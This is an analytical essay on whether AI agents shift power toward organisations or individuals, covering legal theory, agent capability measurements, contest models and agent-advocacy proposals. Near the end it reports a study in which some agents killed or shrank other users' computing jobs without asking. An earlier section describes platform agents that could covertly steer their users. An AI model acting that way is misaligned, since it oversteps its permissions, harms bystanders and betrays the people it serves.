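# AI agents and the balance of power between organisations and individuals

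## What gives organisations the advantage, and what AI agents change

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as a browser, email or code. A tenant who wants a deposit back can ask an agent to read the lease, look up the law, write to the landlord and follow up if the landlord doesn't reply. The landlord can use an agent too, and so can any organised actor, meaning a company, criminal network, state agency or other body that can pool money, staff and data to pursue one aim. Organised actors had the advantage in most of their dealings with private people long before AI existed, and people who study agents disagree about whether agents will increase or reduce that advantage.

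The dealings considered here are contests, in the loose sense that one side tends to gain what the other loses. When a finance company sues a borrower over missed car payments, the contest is legal. When a criminal network phones a pensioner, posing as her bank's fraud department, to persuade her to move her savings, the contest is financial. A contest is informational when it is over who knows what about whom, or over what people come to believe. An intelligence service is in an informational contest when it searches phone and travel records to find out which official spoke to a journalist. These kinds of contest are not tied to particular kinds of organisation, and they can overlap. A company that sets a price after studying a shopper's browsing history is in both a financial and an informational contest.

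### Repeat players and one-shotters

The best-known account of why organisations tend to win comes from the study of courts. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, published in 1974 by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter, asked how a legal system that formally treats everyone alike could keep favouring those who already had more. Twenty-five years later, *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, called it perhaps the most widely cited and influential article in its field.

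Galanter began with the parties to a dispute, whom he divided into repeat players and one-shotters, before turning to the rules and the judges. A repeat player, such as an insurer, prosecutor or finance company, takes part in the same kind of dispute many times, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the means to plan across them all. A one-shotter, usually a private person, rarely faces such a dispute. The stakes are often very high relative to that person's means, as they are for an accident victim or someone accused of a crime. They can also be too low to be worth suing over, as when a shopper is sold less than the stated weight. Galanter treated the two types as ends of a scale, with many people in between.

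Galanter listed nine advantages of the repeat player. The first is experience. A party that has been through a dispute before can prepare for the next one before it starts, so it writes the standard contract, demands the security deposit and keeps the records. Repeat players also benefit from economies of scale, since a firm with specialists on hand pays little to open one more case. Insurers, for instance, employ adjusters who are not lawyers but settle injury claims all day, and a claimant has no equally cheap expert to call. Repeat players also get to know the people who run the institution. Galanter cites a study of a small claims court where the clerk arranged the calendar around the heaviest users and seemed readier to believe a creditor he knew than a debtor he had never met. Finally, a repeat player has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to carry out its threats and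 makes its final offer easier to believe.

Repeat players can also absorb a loss, which gives them an advantage in settlements. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $100,000 at trial. The claim is worth $50,000 on average, but the driver will get either the full sum or nothing, and someone with medical bills may sensibly take $30,000 to avoid the risk. If an insurer took a thousand such claims to trial, it would pay out about $50 million, leaving aside legal costs, with a typical deviation of some 3 per cent. It therefore has no need to pay for certainty, and it saves $20,000 on average for each driver who settles at $30,000. Galanter cites studies of car-injury claims that found a similar pattern, in which insurers overpaid small claims, because they cost more to fight than to settle, and underpaid large ones.

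The remaining four advantages concern rules. A repeat player can lobby for rules that favour it, and can also get them through litigation by choosing which cases a court decides. Galanter's example is a run of suits that car dealers brought against manufacturers under a new statute. A manufacturer could spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a precedent for later cases. Manufacturers settled when the facts favoured the dealer and fought when they did not, so the courts mostly decided cases that suited the manufacturers. Settling was reasonable for a dealer, who would probably never need the precedent. Repeat players are also better at telling which rules will make a practical difference, and can pay to have the useful ones put into effect.

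The data available to Galanter fitted this picture. In a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three American cities, businesses and government bodies were the plaintiffs in almost six cases out of ten, and they won more often than individual plaintiffs. Individuals were the defendants in two thirds of the cases and did worse as defendants than organisations did. These figures do not prove the theory, because a lender that sues only over signed contracts and missed payments would win most of its cases even without the nine advantages.

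Galanter qualified his argument in several ways. Some repeat players are poor, such as the homeless alcoholic who is in court every few weeks, and a rich one-shotter can fight to the end without fearing reprisals in later cases. Organisations also rely on staff who have their own careers to protect. Insurers took some large cases to trial that they should have settled, because no employee wanted to answer for the settlement. The remedies he suggested were better-funded legal services, easier access to legal knowledge, and ways of organising scattered individuals so that they could act together as a repeat player.

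*A Classic at 25*, a retrospective essay from 1999, raises the more basic objection that success in court has rather little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life. The objection has some force here, because criminal networks and intelligence services seldom face their targets in court. Galanter suggested extending his analysis to regulation and lawmaking, but did not discuss fraud or espionage. Still, much of the structure he described applies to both. A fraud ring that makes ten thousand calls can profit even if nearly all of them fail, and each failure helps it improve its script, while a pensioner may lose her savings on a single call. An intelligence service that watches a journalist's contacts can wait years for a source to make a mistake, so the source has to be careful every day.

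### What agents can do in late 2026

Much of the repeat player's edge used to require staff. How much of that work agents can take over depends on how capable they are, and the most widely used yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and record how long they take. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In symbols, with *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon:

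log-odds of success = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*)

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the odds of success are even, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the person.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 20 November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

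The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published that same month, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those timings, as large as the normal variation between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. The doublings also do not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

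Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria of success. METR likens its human baseline to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who lacks an established employee's background. Results are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the evaluations models designed for METR's staff were useful to them, though the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,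 the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's.

These shortfalls probably matter less in contests with individuals than in research. A demand letter, an appeal against a refused claim or a persuasive phone call takes a person minutes or hours, seldom weeks. METR has not timed such jobs, so the comparison is loose. Under METR's method, a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. An organisation that deals with a thousand customers has this kind of work and can run a thousand agents to do it.

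An agent swarm is a group of many agents that run at once, coordinated by one actor towards a common goal. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) mentions about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematical problem. Swarms are also getting cheaper to run. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) describes a test at the software company Cursor in which an older and a newer swarm built the same database program from scratch. The better-coordinated swarm reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. It is less clear whether numbers make a swarm much cleverer than its members, and Naam (2026) doubts it in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, but a swarm would not need to be cleverer than its members to write a thousand letters to a thousand customers.

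### Availability, quality and quantity

The effect of AI agents on the balance of power would be easier to predict if everybody had the same agents, and the same number of them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways access can differ.

*Availability* is whether a person can use an agent at all. It depends on whether anyone offers one where the person lives, whether the law permits it and whether the network can support it, as well as on price, language and skill. A man who reads only Tigrinya may have no agent that can help him appeal against a cancelled benefit, even if capable agents are sold in his city. Access to a chatbot is not enough, because an agent also needs software that lets the model act.

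*Quality* covers how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which tools it can use, and how it tends to behave, such as how hard it bargains. A quality gap is a difference in how capable two parties' agents are. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most for inequality. For example, two neighbours might be overcharged in the same way on their phone bills. One has a free agent that drafts a polite complaint, while the other pays for an agent that can log in to the account, go through a year of bills and find the month when the overcharge began.

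*Quantity* is how many agents a party can run. Someone looking for a flat may have one agent that checks listings and writes to landlords, while a relocation firm has five hundred and answers every new listing in the city within a minute. This quantity gap exists even if all the agents are equally good, but it doesn't necessarily produce an equal gap in results. Sharp and colleagues note that several modest agents sometimes outperform a single better one, but when the agents are too similar, their work overlaps and each additional agent contributes less.

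Even with equal access, users may not benefit equally, because they differ in what they know about the subject and how well they direct an agent. People with no other source of help are likely to rely on their agents most, so a poor answer or an outage hurts them more.

Sharp and colleagues see two differences from earlier digital divides. First, a person who runs many agents is more like an employer with a workforce than the owner of a better tool. Second, agents can interact with each other directly, so a negotiation between a customer and a company may become one between their agents.

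This suggests that agents will affect the advantages on Galanter's list differently. Expertise, record-keeping and the low cost of handling one more case depend largely on labour, which an agent can supply to a one-shotter as well as to a firm. Spreading risk across claims and picking the case that will set a precedent require many claims, which an agent cannot give a private person. It is unclear whether agents will do more to help people who never had staff or to extend the reach of organisations that did. Some writers expect organisations to pull further ahead because they can afford more and better agents. Others expect individuals to catch up because they most lacked expert help. A third group thinks the outcome depends less on the agents than on the courts, regulators and companies that decide what the agents may do.

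## The case that agents widen the gap

The writers who expect organisations to pull further ahead argue that when both sides have agents, the side that can run more of them, and better ones, gains more. In October 2025, Sharp and colleagues wrote that agents were not yet widely deployed. By November 2026, when Colville (2026) listed half a dozen by brand name in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, they had become an ordinary consumer product.

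### Why agents differ from earlier tools

One of the two differences that Sharp and colleagues see between agents and earlier technologies is delegation at scale. It matters because staff wages used to limit what an organisation could take on. A firm that lets 5,000 flats, for example, could always have checked each flat against its inventory when a tenant left and claimed for every scratch, but an hour of a clerk's time cost more than a scratch was worth. With agents, the firm can make all of those claims, while each tenant still has only one deposit to dispute.

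The other difference is that agents compete directly with each other. A family with a slow computer in 2005 was worse off than its neighbours, but the neighbours' faster computer took nothing from the family. When a customer's agent and a company's agent bargain over a repair bill, every pound one side gains comes from the other. A person's agent can therefore improve every year and still get worse results if the company's agent improves faster. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) acknowledges some early evidence that weaker agents lose negotiations, but leaves open whether this inequality is more troubling than existing kinds.

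AI agents may not help less experienced people most, as earlier AI tools did. Several studies inside firms found that AI assistants narrowed the gap between junior staff and their senior colleagues, but in those studies a person did the job with a tool's help. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the effect will survive once agents run whole workflows by themselves. If agents do all the work, the result depends on how good they are and how many each side has.

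Large firms also have records that nobody else has. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a firm uses such records to build better agents, which attract more users and so produce more records. They are discussing competition between firms, but the loop can also work against individuals. Suppose a debt collector sends two versions of a letter to 50,000 people each, and about one person in ten pays. If the payment rates differ by half a percentage point, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the collector learns which wording works better. A person who receives one letter learns almost nothing from it. But the advantage goes to whoever collects the records, and this could be the company that supplies the person's agent, which may see millions of such letters.

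As Sharp and colleagues argue, the quality and quantity of agents may also compound, so that a party with many good agents would be further ahead than either advantage alone could put it. How much further depends on what the extra agents add, since a hundred agents working on a case are no better than ten if the last ninety add nothing.

### What a hundredfold advantage buys

Economists have a simple model for working out what extra effort is worth. Gordon Tullock proposed it in 1980 to study lobbying, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns have the same structure. Both sides put in effort, and their efforts set each side's chance of winning. If the organisation puts in *a* and the individual puts in *b*, then

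individual's chance = *b*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

where *m* sets how strongly effort counts. The numbers that follow are illustrations, and none of them is an estimate for a real contest.

If *m* = 1, the chance of winning is proportional to effort. An organisation that can afford 100 units of agent work then beats an individual who can afford 1 unit 100 times out of 101, or 99 per cent of the time. If the price of agent work falls to a tenth and both sides spend the same money as before, the organisation has 1,000 units and the individual has 10, so the organisation still wins 99 per cent of the time. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Contest Functions* that multiplying both efforts by the same number never changes the result of a formula of this kind. This is true even if effort has diminishing returns. With *m* = ½, the individual wins 9 per cent of the time both before and after the price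 cut.

The result does change if there is a limit to what effort can achieve. Suppose that *x* units of effort have an effect of *x*/(*x* + 10), which rises quickly at first and never reaches 1. The individual's single unit has an effect of 1/11 and the organisation's hundred units have an effect of 10/11, so the individual starts with the same 9 per cent chance. After the tenfold price cut, the individual's 10 units have an effect of 0.5 and the organisation's 1,000 units an effect of 0.99, so the individual's chance rises to 0.5/1.49, or 34 per cent.

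Hirshleifer thought that economists had neglected another possibility, in which the chance depends on the difference between the two efforts:

individual's chance = 1 / (1 + exp(*k* × (*a* − *b*)))

Here a price cut hurts the individual, because it turns a lead of 99 units into a lead of 990.

| How effort counts | Individual's chance at first | After a tenfold price cut | After a hundredfold price cut |
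|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (*m* = 1) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| By its square root (*m* = ½) | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| With a ceiling, *x*/(*x* + 10) | 9% | 34% | 48% |
| By the difference (*k* = 0.02) | 12% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Two people can therefore agree that agents will be cheap for everyone but disagree about who gains, because they differ over what extra effort achieves once organisations and individuals both have plenty of it.

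That probably varies from one kind of contest to another. Jia and colleagues report a result by the economists Baye and Hoppe that applies well to agent swarms. If each side makes a number of independent attempts and the best single attempt wins, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its number of attempts. Suppose an organisation has 100 agents draft an argument and sends only the best draft, while an individual has one agent and one draft. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the organisation's draft is on average 2.5 standard deviations better. If the price of agents then falls tenfold and both sides run ten times as many, the organisation sends the best of 1,000 drafts and the individual the best of 10. The average lead shrinks to 1.7 standard deviations, but the organisation still has the better draft 99 times out of 100. The price cut therefore doesn't help the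 individual where the slightest lead wins, as in an auction or a race to book a flat. It could help a good deal before an ombudsman who only asks whether the complaint is sound.

The model represents a difference in quality as a multiplier on one side's effort. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) gives each contestant one number for how productive its effort is and another for how the returns change as effort grows. These correspond roughly to the quality of an agent and the value of having more of them. If the organisation's agents are twice as effective, the individual's 34 per cent in the contest with a ceiling drops to 20 per cent. Further price cuts would raise it again, but never above one third. Cheaper agents can therefore close a gap in quantity when effort has a ceiling, but they leave a gap in quality in place.

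Being in the right can also multiply the effect of effort. Success in a lawsuit depends on who was at fault as well as on how hard each side tries, and Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, found that whether the outcome is just depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. Suppose having the better case triples the effect of the individual's effort, and both sides' agents are equally good. The tenfold price cut then raises the individual's chance of winning from 23 to 60 per cent in the contest with a ceiling, but leaves it at 3 per cent in the proportional contest.

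The ratio of 100 to 1 also needs justifying, because a company does not spend its whole budget on one customer. If both sides of a proportional contest have $400 at stake and spend whatever serves them best, each spends $100 and wins half the time. If the stakes differ, spending differs in the same ratio. So the organisation outspends the individual a hundredfold only if the case is worth a hundred times as much to it, or if the individual doesn't have the money. A company may fight one refund hard because thousands of other customers could ask for the same, which is the interest in precedent that Galanter described. A journalist's source may have everything at stake and still be unable to match an intelligence service's budget.

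Giving up can then be the sensible choice. In Hirshleifer's example using the difference formula, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side does best to spend about 66 and the second to spend nothing, which leaves the first with 93 per cent of the prize. Anything the second side spent would exceed what it gained in return.

### Whether extra agents keep helping

Measurements of what extra agents achieve come mostly from programming, mathematics, medicine and hacking, so they bear only indirectly on a dispute over a deposit. In the largest test, reported in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues had up to 100 agents work for 12 hours on each of 12 hard tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. When the agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 20 agents achieved between 60 and 94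 per cent of the gain that about 100 brought. When the agents worked as a single team, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried this.

The same test shows that better organisation can raise this apparent ceiling. Ten separate teams of ten scored 27 per cent higher on average than 100 separate agents, and the teams were still improving when the budget ran out. Using more agents also sometimes made up for using a weaker model. On four of eight tasks, teams running on a much smaller model did better than five agents running on a leading OpenAI model for the same total price.

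These methods need a way to tell which attempt is best, and Wang and colleagues had a program that scored every one. A fraud ring can similarly see which calls bring in money. A patient who appeals once against a refused insurance claim has no such score, so ten drafts are of limited use if the patient can't tell which will work.

The benefit of a larger computing budget also differs from task to task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to April 2026 with far larger budgets than usual, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. On difficult health questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about 0.3 points to the score. On advanced mathematics, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points. On a set of hacking exercises, all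 ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million. Forecasting seems to lie in between. *FutureSim* (2026) found that one OpenAI model predicted world events more accurately when it reasoned for longer, but the highest reasoning setting was no better than the one below it. If these results carry over to contests, a person with a small budget loses little when asking about a diagnosis but may lose a lot when an attacker with a large budget probes their home network.

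One reason for the ceilings is that copies of the same agent tend to produce similar reasoning. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents with different set-ups could match or beat sixteen identical ones, because the sixteen mostly repeated one another's reasoning. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many effectively different ideas groups of agents proposed, and found that going from three agents to seven raised the number only from about 3.1 to 3.3. So someone who puts a question to two agents from different companies may already get much of what a large swarm of copies could offer.

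### Many small contests

A hundred agents working on one case can duplicate each other's work, but this isn't a problem when each has its own case. The strongest part of the argument is therefore that agents let an organisation start more contests, which would matter even if extra effort in any single contest were worthless.

A claim is worth bringing when its expected value exceeds its cost. Suppose a company is owed $400 on an unpaid account and has a 70 per cent chance of getting the money if it sues, so the claim is worth $280 on average. If a suit costs $300, the company would lose $20 on average by suing, so it writes the debt off. If agents cut the cost to $60, it would gain $220 on average. At the same odds, the smallest debt worth suing over falls from $429 to $86. A company with 100,000 of these $400 accounts would go from bringing no suits to bringing 100,000, and could expect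 to make $22 million.

The company's arguments are no better than before, and each person it sues still has a 30 per cent chance of keeping the money. People lose more often because they are sued more often. Some of them owe the money, and in those cases the company is only collecting what it is due. But losses rise in the same way when the company pursues a doubtful fee, a marginal claim for damage to a flat or a fraudulent invoice.

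If a company overcharges 100,000 customers by $400 each, and agents cut the cost of suing for everyone, all of those customers could sue. But the dispute would need the attention of far more people on the customers' side. The company decides once to set up a process that covers every account, whereas each customer must notice the overcharge, tell an agent about it, find the receipt and decide whether to accept an offer.

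An agent can shorten this work, but a person has no more time when agents get cheaper. Suppose a dispute used to take five hours of someone's own time and an agent reduces this to one. If claims become cheaper to make and this raises the number of disputes from one a year to ten, the person spends ten hours a year on them instead of five.

Some companies already profit from customers' lack of attention. *AI agents could shift market power towards consumers* (Neely, 2026), a short piece by a business consultant, gives hidden fees and deliberately awkward cancellation as examples of practices that work because customers lack the time to respond. Neely thinks agents could change this, since an agent can read every clause and compare every price. But *Customer inattention pays for much of the economy* (Neely, 2026) cites a newsletter author who expects companies to make things awkward again on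 purpose. This forecast has no data behind it, but a company could, for example, require the account holder to phone personally, which would restore most of the effort that the agent removed.

A person could save more time by letting the agent settle disputes without asking, but would then have to bear the consequences of its mistakes. An organisation can limit mistakes with less checking per case. It can review 1,000 of its 100,000 cases, correct the process and accept a $400 loss on each of the others that still goes wrong. Someone whose agent misses a deadline in an eviction case has no other cases to spread the loss over.

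### What would count against the case

The volume argument depends heavily on the 70 per cent figure. That figure could arise if seven people in ten never respond and lose automatically, while the other three defend themselves and the company drops their cases to avoid paying a lawyer. Suing everybody would then remain profitable until more than 85 per cent of people defended themselves. Agents that routinely watched for court papers and answered them might reach even this high threshold, making the mass suits unprofitable. Evidence that the share of people who respond was rising quickly enough to make organisations bring fewer claims would therefore count against the case, and debt lawsuits are the obvious place to look for it. The argument also assumes that courts don't change their rules, because a new fee of more than $220 a suit would cancel the company's gain.

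How much a quantity gap matters in single contests depends on whether spending more on agents wins more of them. If insurers that spent ten times as much per disputed claim won no larger a share, the ceiling would be real and the gap would matter little. If agents became cheaper for both sides and people with good cases still lost just as often, that would support the proportional model instead.

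Prices can be used to test whether agents ease the limit on people's attention. The examples Neely passes on include cable discounts, which exist because few customers call and threaten to leave, and mortgages, which lenders price on the assumption that only some borrowers will refinance when rates fall. If agents take over this work, the difference between what attentive and inattentive customers pay should shrink as agents spread. But it could also shrink because the discounts disappear, so one would also have to check whether the average price had fallen.

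Whether agents widen the gap depends on how people fare with them compared with how they fared before, so evidence that better agents beat worse ones would not settle the question. In the ratio formula, a side that makes no effort is certain to lose, so a person who previously had no help and no time gains something from even a poor agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* similarly argues that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents might help users resist it. Even if a company's agent outmatched a customer's agent in every negotiation, the customer could still get a better price than by negotiating alone or not at all.

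## The cases that agents narrow the gap, or that institutions decide

Some writers expect agents to narrow the gap because most private people have never had an adviser, and a first adviser usually makes more difference than a hundredth. According to *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025), the American legal system works for disputes worth about $50,000 or more, which lawyers will take on for a share of the winnings. Most disputes are smaller. *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 survey in which clients paid lawyers an average of $260 an hour. At that rate, a tenant who hires a lawyer for eight hours to recover a $2,000 deposit pays $2,080, so she can win and still end up poorer. A firm that lets 5,000 flats has a lawyer anyway. If an agent can do the work for a few dollars, the firm saves some fees, while the tenant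 gets help she couldn't have bought before.

The lawyers in that survey collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an average eight-hour day, because finding clients, chasing bills and running the office took up most of the rest. Agents could do some of this work and so make human lawyers cheaper, even where the law forbids an agent to give legal advice. Sharp and colleagues see a similar opportunity in dealings with the state, where a publicly funded agent could fill in forms and claim benefits on a person's behalf. This would help people on low incomes most, because the paperwork burdens them most.

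All of this assumes that the agent works for the person who uses it.

### Agents that work only for the user

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes representing one side, as a lawyer does, from going back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does. It describes the big online platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and set the terms on which everyone else deals. eBay, for example, detects and prohibits attempts by buyers and sellers to exchange contact details. A platform agent, which such a company supplies and controls, would keep the company in the middle and give it far more information about each user. Targeted advertising today sways few of the people who see it, but an agent that had handled someone's email, shopping and travel for years could steer that person much more precisely. A user who no longer compared products would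 have little chance of noticing.

Kapoor and colleagues instead propose agent advocates, which users control and which act only in their users' interest. An advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a platform's pages and bring back what the user wants without exposing the user to tracking. It could also combine several messaging services into one group chat. A main reason people stay with a service is that their friends are on it, and a combined chat would weaken that reason.

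Digital helpers could free shoppers or tie them down, depending on who controls them. The American legal scholar Rory Van Loo was writing about such helpers before chatbots became common. Sharp and colleagues cite his 2019 work when they suggest that consumers' agents could compare prices, flag deceptive ones and negotiate. Kapoor and colleagues cite him, with others, for an early warning that companies would design their systems to work best with their own agents, so that customers who switched would get worse service.

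Advocates would need a lot of support. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund computing power and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a company that rents out its model can change the terms later. They want competition regulators to stop platforms from shutting advocates out. They also propose clearinghouses, independent services that would secure deals between agents and offer redress when an agent cheats. Through a clearinghouse, a user could tell an agent to deal only with agents of equal capability. That might remove the quality gap in a market where the seller wants the sale, but it would not help someone facing a debt collector in court, because defendants can't choose their opponents.

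Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company selling advocates may later find platform agents more profitable. They expect platform agents to dominate by default because the platforms already have the users, data and money.

A year later, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which shares two authors with that proposal, argued that the main obstacle was permission rather than technology. Many websites block agents, often without telling anyone. The paper proposes that agents should normally be free to do for their users whatever those users may do on a site themselves. Platforms would have to disclose what they block, and agents would have to show that they act for a user. A platform could still restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers, if no milder measure would work, but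 it could not do so to protect its own agent from competition. Agents can burden platforms, some of which told the authors that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor.

The paper mentions two responses to unequal agents: giving everyone a basic agent and matching agents of similar ability, which Kapoor and colleagues also mention. It says a solution is unlikely to be easy. Inequality between users can also grow while platforms lose power over all of them. Suppose a free agent saves one shopper 5 per cent and an expensive agent saves another 15 per cent. The gap between the shoppers has grown, but both get a better deal from the shop.

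### Bargaining that ordinary people can afford

Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts through private deals if bargaining were cheap enough.

Suppose a factory would earn an extra $300,000 by raising its emissions, doing $50 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $500,000 in all. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least $500,000, so it drops the plan. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents could pay it $35 each, or $350,000, to drop the plan, and each would still be $15 better off than with the pollution. Emissions stay down in both cases, but in practice the second deal rarely happens. If each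 resident had to spend two hours taking part, and valued an hour at $20, each would give up $40 worth of time to gain $15.

Krier claims that agents could cut this cost to almost nothing. The agents of 10,000 residents could find each other, agree on a price and make a joint offer within moments. This goes further than giving each person an adviser, because a coalition could also have the advantages that Galanter thought only repeat players had. It could spread the risk of losing across its members, keep a record of the company's past offers and choose which case to take to court.

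Low costs do not remove every obstacle to a deal. If the residents pay, each would prefer the others to pay, and if the factory pays, a single resident can hold out for an absurd sum. To deal with holdouts, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that exaggerating would be pointless, because everyone receives the same price and a figure that is too high may prevent a deal. This is only partly right, because if every owner must receive at least their minimum, the highest figure sets the price for all, and an owner who expects to name it still has a reason to exaggerate. Krier also proposes a periodic tax on the value each owner claims, which would make exaggeration expensive.

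The starting rights also matter more to the balance of power than to the emissions. The residents are $350,000 poorer if the factory begins with the right to pollute. Krier concedes this, and adds that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash now. He leaves the starting rights to courts and democratic politics, and suggests that people who can't afford an agent get vouchers for one, on the model of public defenders. For some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have agents cast equal votes instead of bidding money.

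Krier also says that bargaining cannot stop someone who intends violence, and that the state must enforce the deals agents make. The same limit applies to a fraud ring, which has no interest in a fair price, and to an intelligence service, which doesn't need the consent of the people it watches. His argument is therefore strongest for disputes with companies that need the public's consent to get what they want.

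A reader commenting on Krier's essay points out that some of the effort of bargaining is useful, because it is evidence of how much a person cares. AI already lets people send hundreds of tailored job applications, which makes it harder for employers to find a good match. The same could happen with complaints. A company has some reason to take a letter seriously if it took the customer an afternoon to write, but may have less reason once every customer's agent sends one.

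So far there are more plans than results. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes agents that would represent people faithfully and negotiate cheaply for them. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier, in which agents propose dinners to people at a gathering and negotiate community decisions for them. Planning a dinner is an easy test because the guests mostly want the same thing. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, argues that the outcome for consumers depends partly on whether agents work across platforms or only within one.

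### When everyone brings their own agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when many people's agents have to share something. They ran up to five leading models through 77 scenarios in four settings. In each, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. They also tested silent teams, whose agents could not send messages.

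In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64 per cent, the team 30 per cent and the silent team 7 per cent. The main problem was that no agent took charge. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 82 per cent of the agents in teams of four acted during the night, compared with only 25 per cent in teams of sixteen, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios. GPT agents often killed or shrank other people's jobs without asking, while Opus 5 never did.

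Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could only get a slot if a routine patient moved. A case counted as a success if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient got a new one. When the facts about a patient came in over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's coordinator succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and its team in 57 per cent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 97 and 93 per cent, so most of the team's shortfall came from having the facts spread over several calls. Opus 5's team did worse than its coordinator under both conditions. Its agents often booked a patient for a later day when they should have moved someone else's routine appointment.

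The third setting was a group order or booking in which one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working memory before it committed in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The gap was smaller in the last setting, where four programmers' agents had to merge code before a deadline. Opus 5's team achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, and its coordinator achieved 92 per cent.

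Simple procedures fixed many of the failures. When the researchers told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, finish before ending the call and follow a rule about using information from relatives, the score for Opus 5's team rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above its coordinator's 84. When a rule blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed group orders succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers just ran them again.

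Similar agents can also get in each other's way by making similar choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave random numbers to groups of nine agents. In one comparison, when the members of each group saw different numbers, nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs. The agents overall chose the main option almost exactly as often as when all members of a group saw the same number, so the benefit came from varied choices within each group.

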